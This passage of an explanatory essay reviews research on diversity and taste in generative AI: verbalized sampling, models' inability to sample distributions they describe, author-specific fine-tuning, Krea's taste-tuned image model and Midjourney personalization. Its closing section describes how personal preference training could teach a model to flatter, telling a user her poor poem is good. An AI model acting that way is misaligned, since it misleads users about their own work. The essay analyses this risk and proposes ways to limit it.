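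The paper tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each method produced 30 responses per request. The scores below are one minus the average embedding similarity, as percentages.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

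Asking for probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. In a separate test, asking for probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But asking for a plain list of five responses produced most of the gain in variety, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes did worse.

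Human ratings are stronger evidence that the probabilities help. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories 2.74 on average when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote a list, and 3.06 when it wrote a list with probabilities. The scores for poems were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, the list alone accounted for nearly all the improvement. So the probabilities may matter most in longer writing, where a list can easily contain five versions of the same idea.

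The method lowers quality somewhat. Scores from a model judge fell by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 for two larger ones, on a scale where typical scores were in the low 60s. A version that asks for further sets of five responses in later turns avoided the drop. Users can also set the amount of variety by asking for responses with probabilities below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

### Describing a spread without sampling from it

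These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use don't restore lost variety. *PRISM* (2026) cites their work for the view that the loss comes from training data and learned weights as well as from sampling settings. But Karouzos and colleagues switched off a model's written reasoning and kept sampling one answer at a time, while *Verbalized Sampling* changes what the model is asked to produce.

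In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how both can be right. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times. It answered A every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. For some requests, it preferred one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

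The same model could describe the distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured error as half the total difference between the target shares and the model's, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions for drawing a random number, had average errors of at least 0.43. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities cut the error to 0.03. The prompts stated the target, so the model could copy it, which makes this contrast less impressive.

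A test with opinion surveys is more convincing because the prompt didn't contain the answer. For 100 questions, GPT-4o answered as 100 simulated Americans, and the error against real survey results was 0.46. Asking it directly how the public would answer cut the error to 0.22. The model therefore retained rough information about the range of opinion that its individual answers didn't show.

Jang and colleagues also measured the error in drawing single answers at each training stage of OLMo 2. It rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so DPO added about as much error as SFT. A Mistral model also did much worse than its base model, though its developer says it had SFT and no RLHF. Preference training can therefore add to the problem but isn't necessary for it.

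A practical way to get one goldfish poem is to have the model write five, each with a probability, and let ordinary software pick one at random. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used this approach for characters' names. It takes about five times as much text for each poem used, and it can produce only the kinds of poem that the tuned model still lists.

### Training on one author's books

None of these methods gives a model a style of its own. A model can write five varied poems that are all forgettable, or write nearly the same poem each time in an unmistakable voice. The best evidence that training can produce a definite style that readers like comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025).

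Researchers hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words, each based on a detailed description of its content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. This was supervised fine-tuning and used no preference comparisons.

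The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Models trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
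| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline numbers can make the AI's advantage look larger than it was. When the trained writers judged style, the odds that they chose the AI excerpt were a little under three to one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds of winning. A reader could mistake this ratio for the AI winning eight times as often as it lost.

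Trained writers strongly disliked the prompted models' prose but preferred the fine-tuned models' prose, which suggests that fine-tuning can remove the usual AI style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and trained writers' dislike before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and the size of an author's body of work made little difference. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

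The experiment doesn't show that the models write better than Rushdie or Atwood, because the human excerpts came from other people imitating them. It also included only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so it supports the claim about style but doesn't test variety. We don't know whether the Atwood model would write many different stories or repeat the same one. Each model also learns its taste from an author who may not have agreed to this. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this kind of training should not count as fair use under American copyright law.

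General readers agreed only slightly about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers. An average preference of 70% therefore does little to help a developer predict which general readers will like a particular passage.

### Training toward one team's taste

Krea trained its image generator, FLUX.1 Krea, toward its own team's taste. LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea*, which retells the company's account, says Krea deliberately used mode collapse to push the model toward the kinds of picture it considered ideal. Krea wanted to start from a model whose output was still varied, but many open models had already been fine-tuned too much for this. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, Krea first fine-tuned on fewer than a million selected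 images, then used preference data from its own labellers, who understood the style it wanted.

So preference-based fine-tuning, which critics blame for bland pictures, also helped produce a deliberately opinionated model. This fits the theory, because labellers who share a taste don't need to compromise, and the tuning is meant to amplify their majority choice. On this theory, blandness would come as much from mixing raters with different tastes as from the algorithm.

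Black Forest Labs, Krea's partner, calls the model "opinionated" and says it makes diverse images. Both can be true if the subjects and compositions vary while the look stays recognisable. The model's good results in human preference tests suggest that a definite style isn't necessarily unpopular on average. Krea released the model's 2026 successor in both base and finished versions. It recommends the base version for fine-tuning, calling it diverse and highly malleable, so other people can start from the varied version and train in their own taste.

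### Learning each user's taste

The image generator Midjourney has moved from one shared taste toward many individual ones. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, its models used to fill in whatever a prompt left open with preferences that generally reflected those of its whole community. Users now rank pairs of pictures and can apply the resulting profile to their own prompts, according to Midjourney's help page *Personalization*. They can also use a short code to borrow another user's profile, so people who haven't worked out their own taste can still use a distinctive one.

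The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year* reports that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, has said personalization changes the model's bias and is not a style. Version 7, released in April 2025, turned personalization on by default. Weights & Biases' *Midjourney V7* says users must rate about 200 images to complete a profile.

Heavy use of a product feature is evidence that people want personalization, but it doesn't show how well the profiles predict what they like. Academic tests don't always show this either. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) tests whether a person or a model judge can distinguish a generated image from one that a given user might plausibly have made. Its user profiles are synthetic, so no real user says whether they like the result. PAMELA used real people's ratings, but its predictions for new users were weak.

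### Comparing the three on calibration

A developer who wants to please users can choose a distinctive default, a plain default that is easy to steer, or a default that adapts to each user. The table compares how well each is likely to match what people want.

| Approach | On average | Across the spread of opinion | For one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive default | Good if many users share the taste | Poor from one model, better from several different ones | Excellent for those who share it, poor for others |
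| Plain default that steers well | Usually acceptable | Poor unless users ask for different things | Good for people who can say what they want |
| Per-user taste | Good with enough ratings | Good if the predictions are accurate | Best in principle, weak for new users |

A plain default is sensible when people find it tolerable, but a poor choice when it bores nearly everyone. Suppose again that each reader in the three poetry groups values her favourite form at 1, couplets at 0.4 and the other forms at 0. Among readers who don't ask for a form, always writing couplets gives an average value of 0.4, while always writing haiku gives 0.33. A model that guesses each reader's favourite does better than couplets only if it is right more than 40% of the time, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. If readers valued couplets at 0.2, always writing haiku and guessing at random would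 both do better than always writing couplets.

Steering helps under any of these defaults. If a quarter of readers name the form they want and always get it, the average under the couplet default rises from 0.4 to 0.55. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that developers can combine steering with a strong default. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its steerability after DPO gave it such a default, as long as the KL coefficient was high.

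Steering also has limits. The prompted models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had 20 sample passages and a careful description of the style, far more than most users would supply, and trained writers still preferred the human version nearly three times out of four. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Users must also know what they want and be able to describe it. They can easily ask for a haiku, but it is hard to describe the qualities that make them love one poet and not another.

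A model with a distinctive default displeases more people outright, but how much this matters depends on which other models are available. If three companies each offered a model that defaulted to a different form, readers could choose one that suited them without any company needing information about them. This works only if the models differ, so the evidence that models from different companies are converging in content is more concerning than one model's narrow taste.

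### Too few ratings and too much flattery

Personal taste is hardest for a model to learn in writing, because people rate text slowly. Rating 200 pictures at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, while rating 200 poems at a minute each takes more than three hours.

Small samples are also risky because preference training exaggerates small differences. Suppose a reader with no preference about rhyme compares a rhymed poem with an unrhymed one 50 times. She has about a one-in-ten chance of picking the rhymed poem at least 30 times. If a developer fitted a reward model to her choices alone and used a KL coefficient of 0.1, those 30 choices would make 98% of her poems rhyme. Using data from users with similar tastes, as PAMELA does, reduces this problem but brings back some of the averaging that personalization is meant to avoid.

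The other danger is flattery. Lambert lists agreement with the rater among the known biases in preference data. A shared reward model learns to reward agreement in general, while a personal one can learn which opinions a user likes to hear repeated. This matters more when a user asks whether her poem is any good than when she asks for a picture of a goldfish, because a model trained to please her may say yes even if the poem is bad.

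Developers could limit the damage by using a personal profile only when the model makes something, not when it judges the user's work, opinions and plans. They could also ask raters about longer-term value. Kumar and colleagues' raters expected more challenging advice to help more in the longer term, though they liked it no better at first. A model might therefore flatter a reader less if her profile were built from what she still values a month later rather than from her first reactions, although such a profile would take even longer to collect.
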